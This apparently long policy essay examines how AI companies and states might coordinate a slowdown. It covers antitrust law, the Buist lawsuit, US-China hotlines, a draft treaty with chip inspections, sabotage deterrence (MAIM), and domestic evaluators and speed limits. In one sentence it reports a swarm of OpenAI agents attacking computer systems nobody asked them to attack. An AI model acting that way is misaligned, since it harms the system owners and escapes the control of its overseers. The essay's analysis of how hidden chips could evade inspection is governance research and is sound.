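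The six-week delay is more serious. Lotz quotes Amodei's remark that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and six weeks is almost half of a three-month lead. The delay is also better evidence of restraint than the pause after the July incidents, because it was not a response to a security incident or a credible fear of one. After the July incidents, almost any company would have wanted to find out what had gone wrong.

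Anthropic still had reasons of its own to wait. Stolen weights would be a commercial disaster for the company as well as a danger to everyone else, and an unreliable model is harder to sell. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company was also facing growing criticism from people in AI safety who had once been its closest allies. Sacks had publicly dared it to slow down. A company with no concern for the public might also have delayed, though probably not for the full six weeks.

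Anthropic's shares, which had begun trading less than two weeks earlier, rose on the news. Share prices move for many reasons, so one day's rise doesn't show that investors liked the delay. But they evidently didn't punish it severely, which weakens the common claim that investor pressure prevents a listed company from slowing down. It also makes the delay less of a sacrifice. If investors reward caution, a purely self-interested company has a reason to be cautious, at least as long as its rivals don't get too far ahead.

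## Is it lawful and legitimate for companies to agree to slow down?

American antitrust law lets a company develop its products as slowly as it likes, so Anthropic could legally delay its own model by six weeks. If it agreed on the same delay with OpenAI, both companies would risk lawsuits and perhaps prosecution.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Nearly every contract restrains someone's trade, so the Supreme Court reads the law as forbidding only unreasonable restraints. An agreement need not be in writing, and courts can infer one from what companies say and do.

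### How courts judge agreements between competitors

Courts condemn some agreements outright, or *per se*, including those between competitors to fix prices, limit output or share out customers. Once a plaintiff proves such an agreement, the companies can't defend it by showing that they meant well. Executives who make one can go to prison for up to ten years.

Courts judge most other agreements by their effects, under the rule of reason. The plaintiff must first show that the agreement harms competition, for example by raising prices or slowing innovation. The companies can answer that it also helps competition, perhaps by making their products work together. The plaintiff can still win by showing that the companies could have achieved this benefit in a less harmful way.

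It is unclear which test a court would apply to an agreement to slow down AI. Agreeing not to train larger models for six months looks like a limit on output, but judges hesitate to condemn an unfamiliar kind of agreement outright. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the largest American carmakers of conspiring to hold back devices that reduce exhaust pollution. The carmakers had presented their arrangement as joint work on a public problem. They settled, so no court decided how to treat an agreement to delay a technology.

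Safety may not count as a defence even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineering society had barred its members from discussing fees with clients who had not yet chosen an engineer. The society argued that competing on price would lead engineers to cut corners and endanger the public. The Supreme Court refused to weigh that danger. It held that judges may consider only how an agreement affects competition, because Congress has already decided that competition is good for the public.

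AI companies would be making much the same argument as the engineers if they said that competition makes AI dangerous. They might do better by arguing that a common safety test promotes competition by helping customers choose between products. A court might also treat a risk of extinction differently from a risk of faulty buildings, but companies can't count on that.

The legal risk therefore tends to grow with how much an agreement would slow AI down:

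| What AI companies might do | Likely treatment under Section 1 |
| --- | --- |
| One company delays its own model | Lawful, because there is no agreement |
| Several jointly ask Congress for a speed limit | Lawful, because they may petition the government together |
| They share research on testing for dangerous abilities | Usually lawful |
| They agree on a common safety test | Depends on its effects |
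| They agree to release nothing that fails the test | Depends on its effects, with more risk |
| They agree to train no larger model for six months | Very risky, and perhaps illegal outright |

### Why a slowdown resembles a cartel

The two-developer game could also describe two companies deciding whether to keep their prices high. Each earns 3 if both keep prices high and 2 if both cut them, but a company that cuts its prices alone earns 4. Customers benefit from this prisoner's dilemma because they get low prices when the companies can't trust each other. Antitrust law is meant to keep competitors in this dilemma.

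Courts won't enforce a cartel's contract, so its members have to enforce it themselves. They watch each other and threaten to retaliate against anyone who cheats. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model sustain pacing in the same way. Many measures that would make an AI slowdown more stable would also make it look more like a cartel.

Public promises are an example. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a cinema chain had written to eight film distributors asking them to impose the same restrictions on competing cinemas. Each letter named all eight, so it was common knowledge among the distributors that they had all received the request. The distributors complied, and the Supreme Court allowed this to count as proof of an agreement, although nobody had shown that they had discussed it.

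### The request for an exemption

Amodei saw this problem when he called for a slowdown in September 2026. He wrote that it would help if the US government mediated talks between AI companies, or at least made them possible. According to the Associated Press article *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), he thought the government didn't need to take part but would have to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

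Earlier in the year, some senators had secured a similar, narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the annual defence policy bill, as Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*. Congress had not enacted any exemption when Amodei's essay appeared.

Three days after the essay, Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said that "all of my alarm bells go off" when companies ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time. The FTC enforces antitrust law along with the Justice Department. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) notes that Ferguson was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic.

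Ferguson is concerned about combining an exemption with regulation. An exemption alone might do leading companies little good, because new competitors could overtake them while they held back. Regulation might keep newcomers out, but without an exemption the leaders would still have to compete with each other. With both, they could slow down together without losing their position.

This is a good reason for suspicion, but a sincere safety agreement would need the same combination. Two firms can't keep AI from advancing faster than safety work if a third firm doesn't slow down, so they need some way to include or restrain newcomers. So Ferguson's test can't show whether companies want to avoid a catastrophe or avoid competition.

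In August, Ferguson had also cited near-weekly releases as evidence of healthy competition among model developers, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026). An effective slowdown would probably make releases less frequent, so an antitrust regulator could see what Amodei considers progress on safety as harm to consumers.

The Trump administration dismissed the companies' request as "moat-digging", business slang for protecting themselves from competitors. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes the request as a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. That is much more than the narrow waiver in Amodei's essay. Unlike safety discussions, in which companies can warn each other about dangerous abilities, a coordinated slowdown would let them decide when their customers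 get better products.

### Buist v. Anthropic

On 18 September, six days after the essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. They allege that the companies agreed to improve their products more slowly than they would have under competition, and that subscribers get less for their money as a result. They want to represent paying subscribers across the country and are asking for an injunction and three times their losses, the usual award in a successful antitrust suit.

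The plaintiffs rely on executives' public statements and press reports rather than leaked emails or secret witnesses, as Stan (2026) explains in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*. They say the companies' agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They treat Amodei's essay as an offer and Altman's response as acceptance. They also cite Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, who confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

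They also argue that Amodei's request for a waiver shows the companies knew their coordination was legally risky, and that Altman's refusal to wait for an exemption shows intent. If courts accepted this reasoning, companies would have a reason to stop asking publicly whether a safety agreement is lawful.

The plaintiffs do not allege that the safety concerns are fake, and given *Professional Engineers*, they may not need to. Showing that there was an agreement is harder. Since *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), plaintiffs have had to allege facts that make an agreement plausible, and similar behaviour by competitors is not enough. The film distributors complied with a specific request, whereas the four AI executives endorsed a direction without settling how much to slow down or when. Altman's remark about not waiting referred to work on safety, which need not involve slowing down. The plaintiffs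 would also have to show that subscribers lost something.

On 3 October the case was still at the complaint stage, and the court had not certified a class, so the four plaintiffs were not yet allowed to sue on behalf of other subscribers (Levine, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*). Even if the suit fails, it could make companies more cautious about coordinating, since each new joint statement might become evidence in the next suit.

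The Associated Press reports that the plaintiffs object to AI companies acting without government regulation or an exemption, but not to the companies asking the government for either.

### Lawful ways to cooperate

Evan Miller, a lawyer at Vinson & Elkins, thinks companies have more room for joint safety work than the argument over an antitrust waiver suggests. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller says existing routes offer different degrees of protection and oversight.

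Agency guidance is the simplest option. A company can describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge it. The FTC gives similar advisory opinions. In 2014 the two agencies announced that sharing information about cyberattacks was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, and they could issue a similar statement about sharing information on dangerous AI. But guidance doesn't bind private plaintiffs, so it could not have prevented *Buist*.

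Companies can also write common standards through an independent body. Courts usually accept this because standards help customers, but competitors can abuse the process. In a case that reached the Supreme Court in 1988, makers of steel electrical conduit had packed a fire-safety association's meeting with supporters and won a vote to keep plastic conduit out of its code. They later lost in court. An AI standards body would need to include smaller developers and people with no stake in the industry, so that the leading companies couldn't outvote everyone else.

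Government-run talks can offer more protection if a statute authorises them. Under the Defense Production Act, federal officials can sponsor voluntary agreements between companies, and companies that follow an approved agreement have a defence against antitrust suits. The government used this power in 2020 to coordinate pandemic medical supplies. It would not suit a slowdown well, because Congress wrote the act mainly to secure production.

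Informal encouragement from officials gives companies no such defence. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum* (1940), oil companies that had bought surplus petrol to support prices argued that federal officials had known about the scheme. The Supreme Court held that even tacit approval would not have given them immunity. The companies that signed the White House Accord agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. President Trump's support wouldn't by itself make every agreement they reached at those meetings lawful.

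Most of the antitrust experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption, though many wanted guidance. One warned that industries have a long history of using safety to justify standards that harm competition. Others thought Congress would write a poor law, or one that technology would soon make outdated, whereas agencies can easily change their guidance. The main argument for an exemption is that fear of lawsuits discourages useful cooperation, a point one opponent conceded. Another expert wanted an exemption or guidance for any explicit coordination, to avoid a "slippery slope".

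Guidance is probably enough for sharing research and developing common tests. It seems too weak for an agreement to slow down, because private plaintiffs could still sue and the companies might not be able to use safety as a defence. Congress would have to exempt such an agreement or impose a limit itself. An exemption would only permit companies to slow down. A legal limit would require them to, and companies that merely obey a law aren't making an agreement with each other.

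### Who should set the pace?

An agreement can be lawful and still leave a few executives deciding something that affects everyone. Critics of the companies have objected to this for different reasons, and David Sacks and Ferguson worry mainly about regulatory capture. Burdensome safety rules could favour the leading companies even if nobody intended it, because a company with thousands of employees can afford auditors and lawyers more easily than a start-up. Lawmakers could reduce this risk by applying the strictest rules only to the most capable models, so that the companies asking for the rules would bear most of the cost.

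Wimbish and Dayen (2026), in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, suggest that Anthropic and OpenAI's real reason for wanting to slow down could be to save money, because both are spending so heavily. Wimbish and Dayen also ask why Congress shouldn't just use existing laws.

Fudenberg and Koh's model gives some support to this suspicion. In its worked example, two firms can sustain pacing once the danger reaches 0.5, or about 5 percent a year if one unit of time is ten years. If the rivalry were fiercer, with a rival's progress lowering profits at a rate (β) of 1.9 instead of 1, the threshold would be 0.05, or about half a percent a year. The firms would then gain from slowing down together even when the danger is low, because most of what each gains by racing comes at the other's expense. Their willingness to slow down is therefore weak evidence that AI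 is dangerous.

Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse", but accept that there should be talks about AI safety and propose a way to structure them until Washington provides "real leadership". Nick Rowley, the lead lawyer in *Buist*, goes further and argues that AI could "kill us all" if private agreements between profit-seeking companies control its safety. Rowley shares Amodei's fear of losing control of AI but draws the opposite conclusion about who should be in charge.

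Defenders of the companies can reply that nobody else knows enough to set the limits. Developers see what a new model can do months before the public does, and a regulator that set limits without their help might choose the wrong ones. The companies have also asked for binding rules, which they would have little reason to do if they only wanted to govern themselves. Altman said that OpenAI would welcome a "federal framework that sets consistent safety requirements", and Amodei wants a legal speed limit.

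Their knowledge is a strong reason to consult them, but it doesn't mean they should decide. A company may know best how likely a model is to cause a disaster without knowing any better than others how much risk other people should bear. Their request for binding rules is better evidence of good faith, though companies that hoped to write the rules themselves would make the same request. It would be more convincing if they supported rules that burden them more than their competitors, and let outsiders check the evidence those rules depend on.

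It doesn't help the public if the companies care more about each other, either. Two companies that gave each other's profits as much weight as their own (w = 1) would try to maximise their joint profits, as a cartel does. To serve everyone else, they would have to care about people outside the agreement, and even then they could be wrong about what those people want. Someone waiting for a medical treatment that AI might help discover could prefer a faster pace than the companies choose, while someone who thinks nobody should build superintelligence would prefer a much slower one. Neither has a say when the leaders of a few AI companies agree on a pace.

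## Can rival states rely on a common interest in avoiding disaster?

Congress could order American AI companies to slow down, but no authority can order both the United States and China to do so. An agreement between them would have to be self-enforcing, and whether that is possible depends partly on how much they both fear the same disaster.

### What the two countries share and what divides them

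Neither the United States nor China would gain if terrorists used AI to make a biological weapon. This is the easiest danger for them to agree on, because preventing it requires neither to give up anything it wants. Shultz (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* that even Amodei, who calls his position on China "hawkish", thinks the two countries could probably sign a treaty against this use of AI.

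Losing control of AI would also hurt both countries, but the systems that might escape control are the ones that could bring military and economic power. Each government has to believe in the danger strongly enough to give up some of that power. When Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, he said that AI must develop under human control. ChinaTechNews' *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) notes that President Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity.

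Xi's remark didn't mean that China wanted to slow AI development. Less than two weeks earlier, its foreign ministry had called Amodei's proposal for a slowdown "fearmongering". In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, Leicht and Singer (2026) partly attribute this to China's fierce opposition to any American attempt to contain its economy. They think Beijing may change its mind if Chinese companies see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models.

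The sharpest dispute is over computer chips. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China. Chan told a House committee in 2026 that these controls and a shortage of capital hold Chinese developers back, and he put their best models several months or more behind American ones. Liang Wenfeng, who runs the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, said in 2024 that chip bans were the problem and that money had "never been the problem". CSIS's *Countering China’s Challenge to American AI Leadership* also cites his estimate that Chinese companies need two to four times as much computing power to get the same results.

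A slowdown would therefore carry different risks for the two countries. The United States might lose its lead, while China might fear that an agreement would fix it in second place. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* says that many American policymakers see the contest as zero-sum. In a zero-sum game, one side's gain is the other's loss, so the two sides have nothing to agree on. Because a disaster would ruin both countries, the contest isn't actually zero-sum, but this makes agreement easier only if both governments believe it.

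### Hotlines and declarations

At the end of Xi's visit, the two governments announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. Their statements, both quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), scheduled the next exchange for November. Economic officials had already discussed warning each other early about threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. Wu (2026) reports in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* that the governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces.

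Even enemies can use a hotline, because they need to share only a wish to avoid a war that neither intended. Earlier in 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. If a similar swarm hit Chinese power companies, Beijing might take it for an act of war. Washington could use the hotline to explain what had happened, and would be more convincing if it also sent technical details that helped China stop the agents.

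But the channel does not make racing less attractive. Neither government's announcement defined an incident or required either side to report one. Reporting an accident might reveal how advanced a government's secret models are, so each government has a reason to stay silent about the incidents that matter most.

Larger groups of countries have also issued declarations. On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026).

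Two weeks later the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). On 30 November Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. He wants countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI (UK Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026).

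Britain plans to pursue the compact through its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies that includes both the United States and China. This gives the compact a better chance than the Paris Call of involving the countries that matter most. Its wording may be vaguer, however, since both countries would have to accept it.

All these efforts depend almost entirely on the shared goal. They may help governments learn what others fear, and in an assurance game that could be enough to start cooperation. But the American and Chinese governments can't learn much about each other's plans from a declaration that neither has signed.

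### A treaty with inspections

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, expect superintelligence built with anything like current methods to cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) presents the full treaty they drafted to prevent this, with a commentary. The treaty would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, but let people keep using existing AI.

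The treaty would limit how much computation developers use to train a model, counted in basic arithmetic operations:

| Operations used in training | Rule |
| --- | --- |
| Below 10²² | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve the code and watch the training |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned |
| Above 10²³, when retraining a model older than the treaty | Banned |

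DeepSeek trained its V3 model with about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, so the ban would cover new models trained at a scale already common in 2025. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict this before training it. They chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training computation makes a model dangerous.

To check compliance, each country would have 120 days to register every group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. It would have to keep them in declared buildings. Inspectors would work there continuously, with cameras and power measurements, and could rerun a sample of the declared work to see whether the results matched. If they couldn't tell what some chips were doing, the owner would have to switch those chips off. Other inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to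 the data centre.

The treaty would also ban research into more efficient training methods and better AI chips. Each government would punish violations at home, and American and Chinese officials could interview researchers and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Whistleblowers would get protection from retaliation and, if necessary, asylum.

A country that suspected a breach could demand an explanation within five days. If the answer was unsatisfactory, it could request a surprise inspection. Once the inspection was approved, the suspected country would have to allow it within 24 hours. The treaty's executive council could then order more monitoring, make the country surrender chips or call for sanctions. As a last resort, any member could sabotage, seize or bomb the equipment, and the others would agree not to treat a proportionate attack as aggression. A country could leave with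 a year's notice, but only after giving up its large chip clusters or disabling them permanently.

These provisions have a gap where enforcement matters most, between the United States and China. The council would start with those two countries as its only members and could act only if both agreed. China could therefore veto a surprise inspection on its own territory or any finding that it had broken the treaty, and the United States could do the same. Scher and colleagues partly make up for this by letting both countries run their own intelligence operations and act alone on credible evidence. The two powers would then have much better information about each other than they have now, but their final threat would still be one they could make without a treaty.

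Rival states might be better able to enforce an agreement against other countries than against each other. Only members could own large clusters of AI chips, which would give other countries a reason to join, as the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions did. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States and China agreed, another country would catch up within a couple of years.

The shared goal would first have to motivate the two powers to negotiate. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that neither was worried enough in 2025 to sign an agreement, and therefore suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building measures. The shared goal could also help inspectors, because someone working on a secret project may fear superintelligence as much as rival states do and decide to report the project.

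### Could inspectors catch a cheat?

A treaty can be stable even if inspectors miss some breaches. Suppose two states face the same payoffs as the two developers, so each gets 3 if both hold back. A state that races in secret gets 4 if nobody finds out. If its rival finds out in time, both race and get 2. Cheating then pays only if the chance of being caught is below one-half. If fear of losing control lowers the value of winning alone from 4 to 3.5, a one-third chance of detection is enough to deter cheating. Inspections can therefore be less intrusive when both states fear the technology more.

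Several weak methods of detection can also add up to a strong one. If chip records, spying and whistleblowers each had an independent 30 percent chance of exposing a secret project, the chance of at least one exposing it would be about 66 percent.

Verification may be feasible because frontier AI needs thousands of chips that very few companies can make. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced processors in them, and only the Dutch company ASML builds the machines needed to print those processors. Inspectors can also draw on experience from nuclear monitoring, where the International Atomic Energy Agency uses more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals at facilities around the world.

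Inspectors could also miss some chips without missing a large project. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) describes the aim as making sure that there are "not many" advanced chips at undeclared sites. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would need about two years to reach the treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations. If larger groups were equally efficient, they would take the following times:

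| Hidden H100s | Rough cost | Time to reach the limit | Time to reach 100 times the limit | How hard to find |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | $3 million | 4 months | 32 years | Probably hard |
| 1,000 | $31 million | 12 days | 3 years | Unclear |
| 10,000 | $310 million | 28 hours | 4 months | Probably fairly easy |
| 100,000 | $3.1 billion | 3 hours | 12 days | Easy |

A cheat with 1,000 hidden chips could exceed the limit in under two weeks. But the limit is deliberately low. Training a model a hundred times larger would take the same chips three years, and someone would be likely to notice or talk in that time. A state that wanted to train it faster would need a data centre big enough for intelligence agencies to find.

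The best argument against feasibility is that these times keep shrinking. Scher and colleagues cite research suggesting that the number of operations needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. After four years at that rate, it would have fallen by a factor of 81, and the 1,000 hidden chips could do in about two weeks what would once have taken them three years. Counting chips will therefore keep working only if the ban on research also holds, and that is much harder to check. Large companies employ only about 5,000 leading AI researchers, by Scher and colleagues' estimate, but a few people with ordinary computers might be enough to find a better method. A secret programme could also look much like permitted work, as with biological weapons.

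AI progress since 2025 has made the problem harder. Inspectors can distinguish training from the ordinary use of a finished model fairly well, partly because training needs much faster connections between chips. The draft treaty therefore lets people keep using existing models, which in August 2025 didn't obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence. By September 2026, Amodei was writing that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. A country could now use permitted models on permitted chips to do forbidden research. To stop this, inspectors would have to know what the models were working on, not just whether the chips were training anything.

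Scher and colleagues foresaw this and warned that delay might make verification much more expensive or even impossible. They wrote that secure monitoring devices built into chips could take two to five years to develop. In September 2026, Leicht and Singer still described the science of verification as "nascent" and said it wasn't clear what was technically possible.

On this evidence, inspectors could probably detect a large training project soon if governments let them into data centres. Nobody has shown that they could detect secret research, and this gap matters more as AI does more of the research. The United States and China could start by verifying a limit on large training runs, which would at least slow the most visible part of the race. They shouldn't assume that the limit would still be enough several years later.

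### Threatening sabotage

Rivals that can't agree on inspections may still deter each other. In 2025 the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which each state would threaten to sabotage any rival project that came too close to superintelligence. States would bomb data centres only as a last resort.

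The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers deter an attack by threatening to retaliate. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) stress that MAIM works differently, because a state would disable the dangerous project before anyone could use it. They compare this to American efforts to stop Iran from developing nuclear weapons.

This arrangement needs very little goodwill, because even a state that wanted superintelligence for itself would have reason to stop a rival from getting it first. The threat of sabotage is also more credible than many others, since a state that expects its rival's AI to dominate or destroy it has a strong reason to act. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms punish a breach by racing, which increases the danger from AI. Sabotage would instead slow AI down, but it could start a war.

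Fear of losing control still helps. As Hendrycks and Khoja point out, it gives even a rival's allies a reason to oppose the rival's AI project. It also makes the project less attractive to the state running it.

Critics have found several weaknesses in MAIM:

- **Sabotage may not cost enough.** Iskander Rehman of the RAND research institute and colleagues argue that a state whose project is sabotaged loses the project, which is about what it would lose by giving up voluntarily. So it may as well try.
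- **Rivals may not see enough.** AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues that the problem of watching a rival's progress is bigger than MAIM's authors acknowledge. A state might attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one.
- **There may not be time.** David Abecassis of MIRI argues that once AI can do AI research by itself, it might reach superintelligence within days or weeks.
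- **Nobody may get far enough ahead.** Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, written with Oscar Delaney, questions whether a state could gain a decisive advantage when the United States and China are only months apart.

A numerical example illustrates Rehman and colleagues' objection. Suppose restraint is worth 3 to a state and successful racing is worth 4, while a sabotaged project leaves the state with 3 minus whatever it wasted. If rivals stop 80 percent of attempts, racing is still better than restraint on average unless each failure loses the state more than 0.25, a quarter of the gain from success. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the state would also have to spend heavily on protecting its project, and that its rivals would respond more harshly the longer it continued. That could easily raise the loss above 0.25, but it relies on the rivals' willingness to escalate.

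Hendrycks and Khoja reply to Abecassis that most forecasts have the final stage lasting months to years, which would leave time to respond. They also think a nation whose AI did research by itself could leave a close rival far behind. They concede that poor information and sudden breakthroughs could lead to mistaken attacks, but argue that any race to superintelligence carries this risk. That is a fair reply to someone who prefers an unrestrained race, but a weaker one to someone who prefers a treaty, since inspections would reduce the risk directly. Hendrycks and Khoja also want inspections, and see deterrence as a way to make states accept them.

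*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that stability depends on states being able to watch and sabotage each other, and notes that a government could make both easier for its rivals. But making sabotage easier conflicts with the advice to protect AI companies against theft, because security that keeps model weights away from criminals and spies may also keep out the saboteurs on whom deterrence depends. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if covert sabotage and cyberattacks stopped working, only the threat of missiles would be left.

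MIRI's *Refining MAIM* points out that every version of the threat also depends on there being a stage of development that rivals can detect and interrupt before it's too late. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest drawing the line at fully autonomous AI research, as distinct from research in which AI assists people. Companies now seem to be moving gradually from one to the other, and an outsider might find it very hard to tell when a company had crossed that line.

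### Should democracies coordinate first?

Amodei's plan for slowing AI starts with outside evaluators. Democratic governments and their companies would then agree on limits, and after that the United States would seek coordination with China, though he doesn't insist on following this order strictly. He wants the United States to keep its controls on chip exports throughout. He welcomed the incident hotline but argues that a general pause would be neither feasible nor desirable.

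He argues that a lead over China can give the United States time to be cautious. He told ChinaTalk in early 2025 that if the United States were two years ahead, it might spend six months of that on safety, and that export controls could create that lead. In his September 2026 essay, which Shultz quotes, he wrote that any American slowdown is "limited by the lead". If a slowdown outlasted the lead, he argued, Chinese projects would pull ahead, take the risks that American companies had avoided, and perhaps give China military dominance.

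An advantage of this plan is that the United States could begin without waiting for Beijing. But the lead seems too short for what Amodei wants to do with it. He thinks an extra year or two of work on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause. In 2025 Amodei suggested using a quarter of the lead, which would be about six weeks, as long as Anthropic has already delayed its next model. To gain a year or two, the United States would need either a much longer lead or China's cooperation.

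Anthropic has argued that democracies should seek a longer lead in AI. In May 2026 it described a future in which they have a "commanding lead" by 2028 if they tighten chip controls and stop Chinese companies from copying American models. These measures would also hold back some of Anthropic's competitors, though that doesn't make the argument wrong.

The main objection is that a policy of staying ahead of China weakens the common goal. Shultz argues that Amodei inflames tension with the country whose help matters most for AI safety, and that he implies without evidence that people in China don't care about losing control of AI. Beijing can reasonably ask whether the aim is to avoid a catastrophe or to keep China second. The Toda Peace Institute's *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* objects that danger on the scale Amodei describes doesn't stop at a coalition's borders. The institute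 wants the UN General Assembly to start work on verification, with the countries most exposed to biological and cyber risks helping to set the standards.

Chip controls could also make later verification harder. They give China a reason to build its own supply chain, and inspectors would have more trouble tracking chips from factories they didn't already know.

Defenders of the controls can reply that China called the slowdown fearmongering, so the United States would be giving up its lead for nothing, and that a common goal didn't stop the Soviet Union from secretly building biological weapons while its rivals gave theirs up. This is a good reason not to lift the controls in return for a declaration alone, but less clearly a reason to keep them whatever China does. MIRI's treaty uses access to chips as a reward for accepting inspection, and the United States could make China the same offer,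 releasing chips only as inspectors confirmed where they went. China has less reason to accept inspection if the controls will stay either way.

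## What does enforcement add, and what can it not do?

American companies could accept binding rules at home without waiting for a treaty with China. Neither superpower can easily punish the other, but the US government can inspect a company in San Francisco, fine it and, if necessary, shut down its data centres.

### How big does a penalty need to be?

In the two-developer game, a developer that rushes while its rival holds back gains 1 point. A fine of just over 1 point would deter it if every breach were caught. If a regulator catches only one breach in four, the fine has to be more than 4 points. A developer that expects its rival to rush loses 4 points by holding back, so at the same rate of detection the fine would have to be more than 16 points to stop it from rushing. Catching more breaches works as well as raising fines, and is often more practical, because judges may refuse to impose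 ruinous penalties and a company can't pay more than it owns.

Each developer gets 3 points under mutual restraint and 2 in a mutual rush, so both should want such a law. If it works, nobody rushes and nobody pays a fine. Each is better off as long as inspections, paperwork and delays reduce its payoff by less than 1 point. A company can therefore sincerely ask for regulation while refusing to slow down alone, because a law gives it some assurance that its rivals will have to slow down too.

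A law also covers companies that don't share the goal, including any newcomer whose founder thinks AI is harmless and has no reason to join a voluntary pact.

Fines can do little about the worst disasters. No court would be left to collect one after human extinction, and even a much smaller catastrophe could do more damage than the company responsible could pay for. Lawmakers therefore have to penalise earlier failures, such as skipping a test or hiding an accident.

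### Audits, evaluators, licences and speed limits

An auditor visits at intervals and compares a company's records with a written standard, while an embedded evaluator stays inside the company and may notice problems that nobody thought to include in the standard. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to bring in evaluators from several organisations, with access comparable to that of the company's own risk assessment teams. The evaluators would report incidents and track how much AI research AI systems do on their own, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power.

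Evaluators may see a lot of evidence that they can't publish. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose whether they depended on redacted material. Anthropic's reason is fair, since close rivals who learn each other's methods may race harder. But the public has to trust METR about much of what it found. A government supervisor could see everything and keep it confidential, as bank supervisors do.

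Licensing requires a company to get permission before it acts. The company must show that its AI is safe enough, whereas under ordinary liability law somebody else must show, usually after the harm, that the company was careless. Licensing can prevent a disaster that no fine could compensate for, but it can also be very slow. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that new drugs typically take seven to eight years to get through American and European regulators. Even if an AI licence took a tenth as long, the wait would be longer than the lead that any of today's top companies has over the one behind it.

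A speed limit lets companies build more capable AI but restricts how quickly they do it. Amodei wants the law to make developers wait 60 to 90 days before a significantly more capable model can help improve the next one. His target is recursive self-improvement, which Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defines as an AI system designing and developing its own successor fully autonomously.

Suppose a company has a new model that doubles the speed of its research, and building the next model would take 120 days with the old tools. If the company used the new model at once, it would finish in 60 days. If it had to wait 75 days before using the new model, it would do the first 75 days of work at the old speed and the remaining 45 at double speed, finishing after about 98 days. A 14-day wait like the one Anthropic has adopted would add only a week. A wait causes a longer delay when the new model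 speeds up research more. If the model made research ten times as fast, the company would finish in 12 days without a wait and in about 80 with a 75-day wait.

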